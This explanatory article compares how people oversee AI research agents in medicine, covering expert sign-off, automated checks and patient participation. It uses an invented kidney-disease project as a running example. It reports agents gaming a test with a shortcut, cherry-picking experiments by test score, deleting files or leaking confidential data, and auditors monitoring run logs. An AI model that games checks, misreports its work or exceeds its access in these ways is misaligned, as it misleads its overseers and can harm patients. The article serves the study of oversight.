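# Human oversight of AI-driven medical research: expert review and patient participation compared

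## How AI-driven medical research works and where people take part

Medical research follows a series of steps called the research pipeline. Researchers choose a question, find relevant data, decide what to measure, run an analysis, interpret the result and test it in a laboratory or in patients. Software has long helped with single steps, mostly the analysis. Researchers now hand longer stretches of the pipeline to AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out one or more steps and choose their own next action within them.

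Such an agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser or a program that models proteins. In *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (Armitage, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built several agents, says his laboratory uses them at almost every stage, from refining project ideas to reviewing manuscripts. Some work as assistants, while in other projects the agent comes up with the idea, analyses the data and writes the paper with only some human supervision. Biomni, a free system described in *Meet Biomni* (Xin, 2026), turns a plain-language request into an entire research workflow. Kosmos and OpenScientist are broadly similar systems. Researchers are already using such tools, but there is no consensus on how to use AI in medical research or when to leave it out, as *What doctors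 need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) notes.

### The Virtual Biotech

In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of the Virtual Biotech, a simulated drug company that Zou's group staffed with AI agents. One agent, the "Chief Scientific Officer", agrees on the scope of a question with the human user, assigns parts of the work to specialist agents and combines their findings. Another agent reviews methods and claims, and asks for more analysis where the evidence is incomplete.

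Stanford University's project site, *The Virtual Biotech*, describes three uses of its AI agents. In the largest, agents reviewed 55,984 clinical trials to see whether drugs did better when their target, the molecule a drug acts on, was specific to certain cell types. In another, they assessed the molecule B7-H3 as a target in lung cancer and proposed an antibody that would carry a chemotherapy drug to cells with that molecule. In the third, they looked for reasons the drug vixarelimab had done little for people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

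The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) that the researchers divided the trials among as many as 37,000 agents, which finished in under a week. Drugs with cell-specific targets moved from the first phase of testing to the second more often, reached the market more often and caused fewer side effects. This is an association in old data and may have another explanation, for instance that companies found such targets mainly in diseases that were easier to treat.

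People made decisions mostly at the start and end of the work. They chose the problems and agreed on the scope, and they must now decide which findings are worth testing in the laboratory, since Stanford University presents the results as hypotheses that need further testing. In between, AI agents did the retrieval, the analysis and the first round of criticism. The site doesn't describe patients taking part in any decision, although the data came from trials on patients.

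### The pipeline, step by step

In an invented example, a hospital holds the records of 40,000 people with chronic kidney disease, a slow loss of kidney function that can end in dialysis. Its research team has an AI research agent search those records for a drug, already used for another condition, that might slow the disease. A senior kidney specialist will supervise.

People still tend to set the research question. In McKinsey's *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*, Zou recounts that scientists gave the Virtual Lab, an earlier system from his group, the problem of finding molecules that would bind to recent COVID-19 variants, and told the agents the budget for experiments. The agents made large choices within that aim, such as choosing nanobodies over conventional antibodies. Nanobodies are smaller and easier to design by computer, according to The Stanford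 Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). In the kidney project, the specialist would check that the question can be answered from hospital records and hasn't been answered already. A patient might want to decide whether the team should look first for something that slows the disease or something that relieves the exhaustion and itching that often come with it.

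**The data.** Agents can search large databases and convert differently organised records into one format, but they need information about how people made those records. Zou told McKinsey that an agent will make invalid assumptions if nobody specifies how a dataset's missing entries were filled in. The specialist would therefore check the missing entries, the drug names and the prescription dates. Patients might ask whether the hospital may use their records for this purpose, whether a drug company may profit from the result, and what to do about people who rarely get to a hospital and so hardly appear in the data.

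Somebody has to choose the outcome measure, which defines what "slowing the disease" means. The nearest real counterpart to the kidney project is EmulatRx, a team of five agents that Weill Cornell describes in *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. Its "Trialist" agent reviews past studies and extracts their eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes to outline a new trial. This saves labour but also carries forward whatever earlier researchers chose to measure. The kidney agent would probably use the yearly fall in filtration rate (how well the kidneys clear waste, estimated from a blood test), because nearly every record contains it. The specialist would ask whether laboratories measured it consistently and whether it predicts kidney failure. A patient might care more about the years left before dialysis, or about being well enough to work, which the records may not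 contain.

Agents do most of the work in the analysis stage. Kyle Swanson, who led the Virtual Lab project with Zou, told The Stanford Daily that its agents did most of the scientific design and wrote most of the code. A supervisor can check an agent's work against two documents. The statistical analysis plan sets in advance which patients, variables and methods the team will use. The run log records the steps, code and intermediate results that the agent produced before reaching its finding.

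Suppose the kidney agent compares people who took a certain drug with people who never did, and counts the years from diagnosis to dialysis. Doctors usually prescribe this drug about two years after diagnosis. People who needed dialysis before then probably never received the drug, so they are counted in the comparison group. Most people in the drug group, by contrast, went about two years without dialysis before they started the drug, so even a drug that does nothing will seem to protect the kidneys. A specialist who reads the code carefully could find this error. Patients have less to decide at this step, though they might want a say in which groups the team analyses separately, such as people who also have diabetes.

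Even a small mistake of this sort can affect which tools an agent uses next and which evidence it relies on. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that got a routine question about a molecule's side effects wrong and carried on from there. If the kidney agent ranks its candidate drugs by the flawed comparison, it may spend the rest of its run on the wrong ones.

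At the interpretation stage, agents also draft the findings and criticise one another's drafts. This criticism can be weak. Swanson found the Virtual Lab's agents "too agreeable with each other". AI-assisted writing also introduces errors. Marshall reports a study in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and in one in 277 by early 2026. The specialist would check that the cited papers exist and that the draft does not present an association as a cause. A patient might want to decide how large a benefit must be to matter. For example, people may disagree about whether a drug that delays dialysis by six months but causes daily nausea is worthwhile.

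Agents cannot yet work in the physical world, Zou told Armitage, so people have to test what they propose. The Virtual Lab produced 92 candidate nanobodies, and several showed promise when scientists at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, tested them in the laboratory. John Pak of Biohub told The Stanford Daily that the agents lacked information about the laboratory's equipment and its staff's interests, so the scientists had to choose among the recommendations. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* puts the human share of the content generated in the project at about 1%. That figure does not reflect people's decisions about which problem to study and which proposals to pursue.

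Testing also costs more than running the AI. Zou told McKinsey that the Virtual Lab's agents cost a few hundred dollars to design and run, and that making and testing the proteins cost more. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each answers only part of the question, so untested candidates accumulate. 爱范儿 describes a search in which 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to 20.

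If the kidney agent returns twelve plausible drugs and the hospital can afford only one trial, someone has to choose which drug to test. The specialist would consider the strength of the evidence and safe doses. Patients might want to consider which side effects they would tolerate and the number of hospital visits, and to decide whether the trial should go ahead.

### Two kinds of oversight

The specialist in this example carries out supervisory review, in which a qualified person inspects what the system has done and approves, corrects or rejects it. If the hospital gave kidney patients a share in the decisions listed above, it would be using participatory design, in which people affected by the research share decisions about its aims, data, methods or continuation. The two approaches differ in four ways.

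| | Supervisory review | Participatory design |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A qualified person, such as a statistician or senior doctor | People affected by the research, together with the researchers |
| When | Once the agent has produced something to inspect | From the choice of question onwards |
| What they decide | Whether the work is sound enough to accept | What the work is for, what it uses and measures, and whether it continues |
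| What happens if they object | The team corrects the work or discards the result | The project changes or stops, provided the participants have the authority to insist |

The last row separates participatory design from much of what hospitals and funders call patient and public involvement. This older, broader term covers research done with or by patients and the public, not research done on them or explained to them afterwards. A panel that comments on a draft leaflet is involved in the research, but it has no share in the decisions if the research team is free to ignore its comments.

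Two phrases from engineering describe how closely a person supervises an automated system. A human *in* the loop approves each step before the next begins, while a human *on* the loop watches the system run and may intervene. The kidney specialist would be in the loop if the agent had to wait for the specialist to approve the patient list before analysing anything, and on the loop if the agent ran to the end while the specialist followed the run log.

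Researchers use the terms loosely. Zou called the Virtual Lab a "human-in-the-loop process" because scientists set its problem and gave feedback, but much of what he described to McKinsey is closer to being on the loop. The agents hold their meetings in English so that researchers can listen and interject. However, each meeting lasts between a few seconds and a minute, and several run in parallel, so researchers have little time to interrupt and will often read the transcript afterward.

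Neither phrase specifies who the human is, so the person in the loop could be a patient or a professor. That is determined at each decision gate, a point where the pipeline cannot continue until a named person or group has decided. A hospital can put a specialist at one gate and a group of patients at another, so a single project can combine supervisory review with a participatory design.

### Errors and misdirected choices

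Oversight has to deal with two kinds of failure. The first is error, meaning a wrong answer to the question the researchers asked. Examples are the two built-in years in the kidney analysis and a reference to a paper that does not exist. Another competent person could in principle find either by redoing the work.

A choice is misdirected when the team asks the wrong question, measures the wrong outcome or puts data to the wrong use. Suppose the kidney agent correctly reports that a drug slows the fall in filtration rate, and a later trial confirms it. The drug also leaves people too tired to work, which nobody measured, and most patients stop taking it. Repeating the analysis would give the same correct result, because the fault lies in what the team chose to measure.

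The boundary between an error and a misdirected choice is not always clear. If the records leave out people who rarely reach a hospital, it is an error to claim that the drug works for everyone with kidney disease. Limiting the claim to hospital patients removes the error, but the project may still have neglected the people most in need. Whether the choice was misdirected depends on whose needs the project was meant to serve, which, unlike the date of a prescription, is open to disagreement.

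Experts and patients can notice some of the same failures. An experienced doctor may see that a laboratory value is a poor stand-in for how patients feel. A patient may know that many people collect a drug from the pharmacy and never take it, which would undermine an analysis that treats every prescription as a treatment. Still, supervisors usually begin their review after the main choices have been made, and the standard question they ask is whether the work is correct.

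### Three views of who should oversee the work

Some people think research institutions should rely on expert sign-off, because judging medical evidence takes training and a named professional should answer for the result. Others would rely on software that automatically tests data, code and claims, because AI agents produce more work than people can read. A third group argues that the choices in a research pipeline are partly choices about other people's lives and records, so researchers should share decisions with the patients and communities affected.

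The three camps disagree partly about facts. The case for expert sign-off depends on reviewers having enough time and information to find a large share of the errors in front of them. The case for automatic checks depends on what share of the possible problems a computer can test for. The case for shared decisions depends on evidence that involving patients changes what researchers do enough to justify the time it takes. The camps also disagree about whether the power to stop a project should rest only with the experts and institutions that run it or also with the people it affects.

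## The case for expert sign-off

In most medical research, named people already approve the work and answer for it. A principal investigator submits the plan to an ethics committee, authors put their names to the paper, and a regulator with doubts about a trial knows which company to question. Supporters of expert sign-off would extend this arrangement to AI research agents by having a qualified person review the agent's work and take responsibility for the result. In patient care, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend a similar arrangement, in which clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues note in *Clinician in the loop* (2026).

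One argument for expert sign-off is that some errors take expertise to spot. The flawed drug comparison in the kidney project would run without an error message. To notice the two built-in years, a reviewer has to know when doctors prescribe the drug, and it helps to have seen the same mistake before.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine work. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the test marked it correct. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. With different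 flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer.

The argument from expertise may not hold for much longer. AI systems working alone can outperform people who use the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Such tasks cover only part of a doctor's work, and solving a set case is different from checking a run log. But if software becomes better than experts at reviewing research, supporters of sign-off will have to rely on their other argument, that somebody must be responsible.

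### Responsibility and authorship

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) make this argument in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (*Frontiers in Genetics*). They hold that you are morally responsible for an outcome if you helped to cause it, had a duty concerning it, and are the kind of being that can have duties. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child caused the damage but isn't to blame, though the parent who should have been watching may be.

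They compare today's agents to the child. An agent can cause things to happen, but in their view it doesn't understand moral obligations and has no motivation of its own to meet them. They acknowledge that some philosophers use a less demanding standard, and that later systems might meet even their own stricter one. They conclude that, for now, an agent cannot be an author, because authors must be able to take responsibility for their work.

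Medical journals largely agree. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose *Use of AI by Authors* rules out AI authors for the same reason and makes humans responsible for any submitted material that AI helped to produce. An agent may still write every word of a paper. Pennock's earlier *AI and Responsible Authorship* described authorship as less about writing the text than authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence. On that view, the central act of authorship is signing the paper, which a human still does.

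Resnik and colleagues derive three duties for scientists who use agents.

- **Oversee the agent.** Scientists should treat it as if it were a graduate student, who will make mistakes and need criticism, and should take part at the main decision points. The paper opens with an imagined scientist who leaves an agent alone for two weeks, likes the resulting draft, revises it and sends it to a journal. Resnik and colleagues want to prevent cases like this, in which no human has done enough to qualify as an author. If it happens anyway, someone could still audit the data or repeat an experiment, but they consider this second best.
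- **Disclose what it did.** The paper should name the system and its version and state its exact contribution, such as whether it designed the experiments. Readers can then judge how far to trust each part. The three also suggest giving every agent a tracking number, like the serial number on a microscope, so that scientists can link recurring errors to a particular system.
- **Answer for the result.** After publication, the scientists should respond to questions, share data and code, correct mistakes and face any allegation of misconduct. If the agent invented data, they are responsible. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, and the three think that using AI for research without reviewing its output would qualify. They also say that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness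 begins.

The last duty seems harsh, since universities don't usually hold a professor fully responsible for a student's fraud. Resnik and colleagues reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible, which ethicists call a responsibility gap. Unlike a student, an agent can't take the blame. This shows that some person or organisation should answer for the agent's work, but not whether that should be the scientist, the university or the company that built the agent.

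In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) agrees that an AI system cannot answer for a paper, but argues that the sciences don't in fact require this of authors. One alternative Levy offers is to hold each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. This may describe current practice better than the official rule does, since a geneticist and a statistician who write a paper together often couldn't defend each other's work. But no one would answer for the agent's share of the work unless the team assigned it to someone by name. Resnik and colleagues would keep the stricter rule because flawed data can harm the public, for instance when a regulator approves a product based on it.

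There is also the practical objection that close supervision defeats the purpose of a system built to work alone. The three answer that researchers shouldn't sacrifice rigour for efficiency, and they cite agents that deleted files or shared confidential information. They accept that some work, such as screening molecules, might one day need much less supervision. Under even stricter guidance in *AI and authorship* (2026), human authors would verify the citations, data, code, statistical claims and conclusions in anything AI helped to produce. For the kidney project, this checking could take longer than the agent's whole run.

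### The forms sign-off can take

Institutions can spread this work out in several ways. The most thorough is to require approval at decision gates, which the kidney project might place after the patient list and again after the statistical analysis plan. An early gate can stop a mistake before later steps build on it. However, gates delay the project and require a specialist to be available whenever the agent stops.

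Not every step justifies expert sign-off. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends matching oversight to clinical risk. Staff might audit administrative tasks afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need control points in advance. In a research pipeline, experts should probably approve the choice of comparison group before the work proceeds, while staff could audit the format of the reference list later.

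Sampling suits tasks that an agent repeats many times. Suppose the kidney agent reads 10,000 doctors' notes to record which patients suffer from itching, and the specialist checks 100 of them at random. If the agent misread 3% of the notes, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one misread note. If it misread only ten of the 10,000, the chance drops to about 10%. Sampling also can't reveal the two missing years in the drug comparison, because each patient's record is accurate and the fault lies in how the agent compares the records.

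A team can also appoint two reviewers. If each finds a hypothetical 60% of the errors and they miss errors independently, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. But if both overlook the same difficult errors, the second finds almost nothing new. The reviewers should therefore work separately and have different expertise. A kidney specialist and a statistician would probably do better than two kidney specialists.

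Escalation saves experts' time by sending them only the doubtful cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) gives the example of software that reads prostate scans and passes uncertain ones to manual review. Users must also send a case to a radiologist, and record why, if the image is poor or the result doesn't seem to fit the scan. Escalation works only when the software or the user notices that something is wrong. The fruit fly agent produced a tidy file with plausible numbers, so nobody would have had a reason to escalate it.

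### Four conditions for meaningful review

Any of these arrangements can fail if the reviewer is badly placed to judge the work. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who argue that involving a clinician provides meaningful oversight only if the clinician knows how the system works, has enough time to check its output, has the authority to challenge it and has the practical means to intervene. They wrote about patient care, but each condition has a counterpart for a researcher who reviews an agent's analysis.

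A reviewer's expertise includes knowing how the agent tends to fail. In the fly laboratory, agents sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks reasonable, so a reviewer is unlikely to find the problem without knowing to look for it. Passi and Singh point out that agents' explanations of their own work are often incomplete or wrong, so the reviewer also needs the run log.

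Even a complete log is of little use to someone without time to read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages on this simple question, totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Nobody could read everything that the Virtual Biotech's 37,000 agents produced. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, suggest that hospitals may also fill the time they expect AI to save with extra work before allowing for the checking that remains. Their evidence on AI comes from a handful of Reddit discussions, so this is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

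A reviewer's authority depends on their position. A junior statistician may find the flaw in the kidney analysis and still struggle to reject a result that the head of department has promised to a funder. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it. Atiku and colleagues count oversight as working even if the reviewer lacks the final say, provided the reviewer can take a problem to someone who will act on it.

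A specialist's ability to intervene depends partly on the technical setup. A specialist may have the authority to reject the patient list, but the decision comes too late if the agent has already overwritten the original data or sent its results to collaborators. The kidney team would need saved copies of each stage and a way to restart the analysis from the corrected step.

Atiku and colleagues stress that whether a reviewer meets the conditions depends on the task as well as the person. The kidney specialist may be well equipped to judge the outcome measure but struggle to check 3,000 lines of code, and a single signature on the whole project would hide that difference.

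### The moral crumple zone

Critics argue that sign-off rarely meets these conditions in practice. They say it becomes nominal review, in which the signer lacks the time, knowledge, information or authority to change the result but takes the blame when something goes wrong.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents. They say builders often find it easier to add a confirmation button than to tell users clearly what the agent has done. The button makes the user appear to be in control, although the makers' design largely determines what the user can see and change.

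Toro-Tobon and colleagues show how a doctor who is nominally free to disagree with an AI tool can have strong reasons not to. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for the delay.

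The law can add to this pressure. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain why an injured patient in England would usually find it easier to sue the doctor than the software company. To sue the company, the patient must prove a defect in an opaque system, under a 1987 law that appears not to cover software sold on its own. The hospital normally pays the damages, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) adds that a lawsuit harms the doctor professionally and personally whoever pays, and that the developer has little incentive to improve a product if someone else is held responsible for its errors. So nominal review is unfair to the reviewer and may leave the source of the error uncorrected.

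Defenders of sign-off can accept nearly all of these criticisms and reply that they apply only to badly designed review. Passi and Singh similarly consider users necessary to oversight, but object to making them responsible for systems that weren't designed to be overseen. They want builders to let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and employers to provide time, training and staff. Research institutions may need dedicated AI-validation specialists, according to The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*.

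Others would change the reviewer's role. The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes clear and limited roles for clinicians, with training and continued monitoring, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Lawton and colleagues suggest that a diabetes system could predict what would happen under each treatment instead of recommending one. The doctor and patient would then decide together, and the doctor could more fairly accept liability for the decision. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, proposes shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

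The reply is partly sound, since a bad example of review doesn't discredit every kind. But defenders could use it to excuse any failure by saying afterwards that the review was badly designed. They need to specify beforehand what adequate review requires, and then show that reviewers who have it find a large share of the errors. They also need to account for the time review takes. If proper review of the kidney analysis takes as long as doing the analysis by hand, the agent has saved little time. Price seems to recognise the problem, at least for hospitals with few staff, and hopes that medical AI will eventually work safely without constant supervision by clinicians. There is also little evidence on whether naming a responsible person helps after an error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026), a review of studies in and around nursing, found none that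 evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

### From patient care to research

Most of this argument comes from clinical care, and some of it applies directly to research. Like doctors, researchers are short of time, supervise systems they didn't build, and may trust a confident output more than they should. But their position differs from a doctor's in ways that affect both sides of the argument.

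Researchers can usually take more time than the endocrinologist, who has a patient in the room. Nobody is harmed if the kidney team spends another two weeks on its analysis, and the team can rerun the code with one assumption changed, which a doctor cannot do with a consultation. But the endocrinologist has examined the thyroid and formed an independent opinion. The kidney specialist knows the 40,000 patients only through their records and the agent's tables, and may have to rebuild part of the analysis for a second opinion.

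A scientific finding also includes a claim about method, so a correct answer is not enough. A doctor can reasonably act on an accurate diagnosis without knowing how the software reached it, but the fly laboratory rejected an analysis with acceptable numbers because of its method. Reviewers who check only the final output would miss this kind of failure.

Blame also falls differently in research. Lawton and colleagues' legal argument depends on an injured patient who can sue the nearest doctor. A flawed research finding may reach patients years later, through other studies and a treatment guideline, so its author is more likely to face a retraction or a misconduct inquiry than a negligence claim. Holding the author responsible is often fairer than holding a doctor responsible, because a lead scientist often chooses the agent, sets its task and decides whether to publish, whereas hospitals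 commonly choose the software their doctors use. A statistician or junior colleague whom the team brings in at the end to approve the work is at greater risk of becoming a crumple zone.

Finally, researchers and doctors have different reasons to defer to AI. The endocrinologist may accept a false alarm for fear of missing a cancer, and legal protection for doctors who override the software could help. A kidney researcher who rejects the agent's finding loses a publication. Legal protection would not remove that incentive, so the project would need at least one reviewer who gains nothing from the paper.

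## The case for relying on automatic checks

Software that re-runs an analysis gains nothing from the resulting paper, and it checks the thousandth analysis the same way as the first. Some researchers therefore want findings to rest mainly on checks that don't depend on human attention, which they consider too scarce and unreliable to be the main safeguard. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that FARS, a system that does machine-learning research on its own, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours in early 2026, or about one every two and a half hours.

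The simplest automatic check for the kidney project is to run the agent's code again on the same records and compare the results with the report, which would expose invented numbers. An exact match may also require using the same random seed, the number that determines any random choices the code makes.

Held-out data protects against flukes. The hospital would lock away the records of 10,000 of its 40,000 patients before the agent starts. Suppose the agent then compares 200 drugs, none of which works. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten will seem to work by chance. If the team tests those ten on the locked records, on average fewer than one will seem to work again.

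The run log shows whether the agent tried 200 drugs or one, and software can compare the log with the draft. To replicate the study independently, another team or agent would repeat it with a different hospital's records. A laboratory could also test the drug on kidney cells.

The checks that use patient records could all miss the two built-in years in the drug comparison. Rerunning the code would give the same answer, and the flaw would also distort results from the locked records and the other hospital's records. However, a specialist could design a test for it. The team would repeat the comparison with a product that has no plausible effect on the kidneys, such as a lubricating eye drop that doctors also tend to prescribe about two years after diagnosis. If the eye drop seems to delay dialysis, the method is faulty. Once an expert has thought of this test, software can apply it to every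 similar study.

### The ladder of checks

Some checks prove much more than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that mainly covers AI systems doing AI research, ranks checks on a ladder with eight rungs, based on whether passing the check means that the claim is true and how hard it would be for an agent to pass without being right. The last column below adds possible counterparts in the kidney project.

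| Rung | Check | Where researchers use it | In the kidney project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof that software verifies | Theorem proving | None for the main finding |
| 2 | Tests that run the code | Coding agents | The code gives the right answer for made-up patients |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The drug protects kidney cells in a dish |
| 4 | Tracing claims to their sources | Literature reviews | The cited papers exist and support the draft |
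| 5 | Stand-in scores, including those from trained models | Agents that repeat work until a score improves | A model scores how promising each drug looks |
| 6 | Expert judgement | Human–AI teams | The specialist reads the analysis |
| 7 | Agreement among agents, or activity logs alone | Multi-agent systems | Several agents favour the same drug |
| 8 | A model's own judgement | Language models as judges | The agent grades its own report |

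The ranking orders checks by how independent they are of the agent. Formal proof is first because software checks every logical step, so a fluent argument can't get a wrong step accepted. Expert judgement is sixth because a persuasive report can mislead a person. But a more independent check isn't always more useful. The fruit fly analysis passed an automatic test, and the scientists found its faulty method only by reading the steps.

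Medical research has checks on most of the lower rungs, but nobody can prove from axioms that a drug protects the kidneys. Randomised trials probably belong on the third rung, with other physical tests. An agent that designs a trial or predicts its outcome can't use that check, because the trial hasn't happened yet. Ding and colleagues explain that such agents instead show their reasoning and sources. A reviewer can confirm that the evidence exists and that the argument is coherent, but the conclusion may still be wrong. In their example, an agent points to a real shadow on a chest X-ray but makes the wrong diagnosis.

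A single report often contains claims from several rungs. The kidney agent's code might pass every test and its references might all be accurate, but only the specialist has judged its claim that the drug delays dialysis. Ding and colleagues warn that readers may trust the weakly tested claim because of the well-tested ones beside it.

### What research systems release

Outsiders need an agent's materials to repeat its work. Ding and colleagues examined the papers and public code for 24 research systems. The developers of 20 systems (83%) had released their code, but only nine (38%) had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The developers of 16 systems disclosed how they chose the result they reported. For the other eight, readers can't tell whether the reported result came from the only attempt or was the best of many.

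Nine of the systems fed results back into their next round of work. Seven used an internal signal, such as a benchmark score, to drive this loop, and another system's developers gave no evidence of how theirs worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment.

These figures are approximate. A second coder reclassified ten systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on released materials in 90% of cases, but on how developers selected results in only 60%. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. Nineteen of the systems do AI research. Unlike most AI researchers, medical teams usually can't publish their data along with the code because it includes patients' records, so somebody with access to the hospital's data would have to repeat the kidney analysis.

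### An AI auditor with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much these materials help. They studied two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To make sure that neither had seen the answers in training, they invented a puzzle about sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They then looked for four flaws:

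- Choosing convenient test datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four of the 20 on offer in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it couldn't.
- Letting test data leak into training. Neither system did this. But both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without disclosing it in the paper.
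- Reporting only the most flattering measure. The three researchers found no evidence of this either, though the choice of measure was often arbitrary. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported that measure alone in all 20 runs.
- Running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. Both systems were prone to this.

To test for the last flaw, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate studies, ranked by their results in training and validation. They then reversed the final test scores so that the weakest candidate had the best score. A sound selection process would ignore this change, because researchers should use the final test only once, after they have chosen. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the weakest candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. In the kidney project, the agent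 itself must therefore have no access to the locked records while it is choosing a drug.

The researchers next tested whether an AI auditor, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the flaws. For each flaw, they prepared 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the run logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, and the share of flaws it detected rose from 47% to 78%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with any paper from such a system.

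Even with everything available, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the auditor would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. People would have to sort through these warnings, using up the attention the auditor was meant to save.

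The experiment is also limited as evidence about medicine because it covered only machine learning. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and a newer model would probably score higher. Still, all four flaws were easier to find with the logs and code, and there is little reason to expect a medical paper to reveal more about discarded analyses than a machine-learning paper.

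### Automated systematic reviews

The most direct medical evidence for automation comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often pool their results. Reviewers screen thousands of citations to find eligible studies, then extract the data from each eligible study. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, which uses language models for both tasks.

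| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data points extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test used 32,357 citations, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points. For every 100 eligible studies, the human researchers would miss about 18 and otto-SR would miss about three.

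The otto-SR team then repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. Cao says in a 2026 conference abstract of the same title that this took two days, and estimates that the traditional method would have taken about 12 work-years. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

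People still did some of the checking. The answer key for the screening test came from the original reviewers' decisions, and two people examined every discrepancy in the Cochrane reviews and verified the system's output for the new pooled results. The study is good evidence that software can do the first pass better than people, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody checked the software's work afterwards.

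*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that leaves more decisions to people. Its ten stages run from defining the question to checking the finished manuscript. At five mandatory decision gates, people define the question, settle disagreements over which studies to include, choose the type of analysis, grade the evidence and interpret the result.

Lin and Yeh acknowledge that otto-SR's results suggest full automation can beat people on individual tasks, so they don't claim that these gates make the reviews more accurate. They instead call the gates "trust-building mechanisms" for new questions, where no established review exists to compare against. They think the effect of oversight on the whole pipeline's accuracy should be tested. A reviewer might correct the software's mistakes, but might also overrule it when it is right. Lin and Yeh have no validation data for their own system,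 and they point out that otto-SR's evaluation relied partly on a language model as judge.

Lin and Yeh also discuss how errors build up. If each of ten stages were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 60% of reviews would be error-free (0.95¹⁰). They think this figure is too pessimistic, partly because people at the gates correct some of the mistakes. This is a reason to expect the gates to help, but it is not yet evidence that they do.

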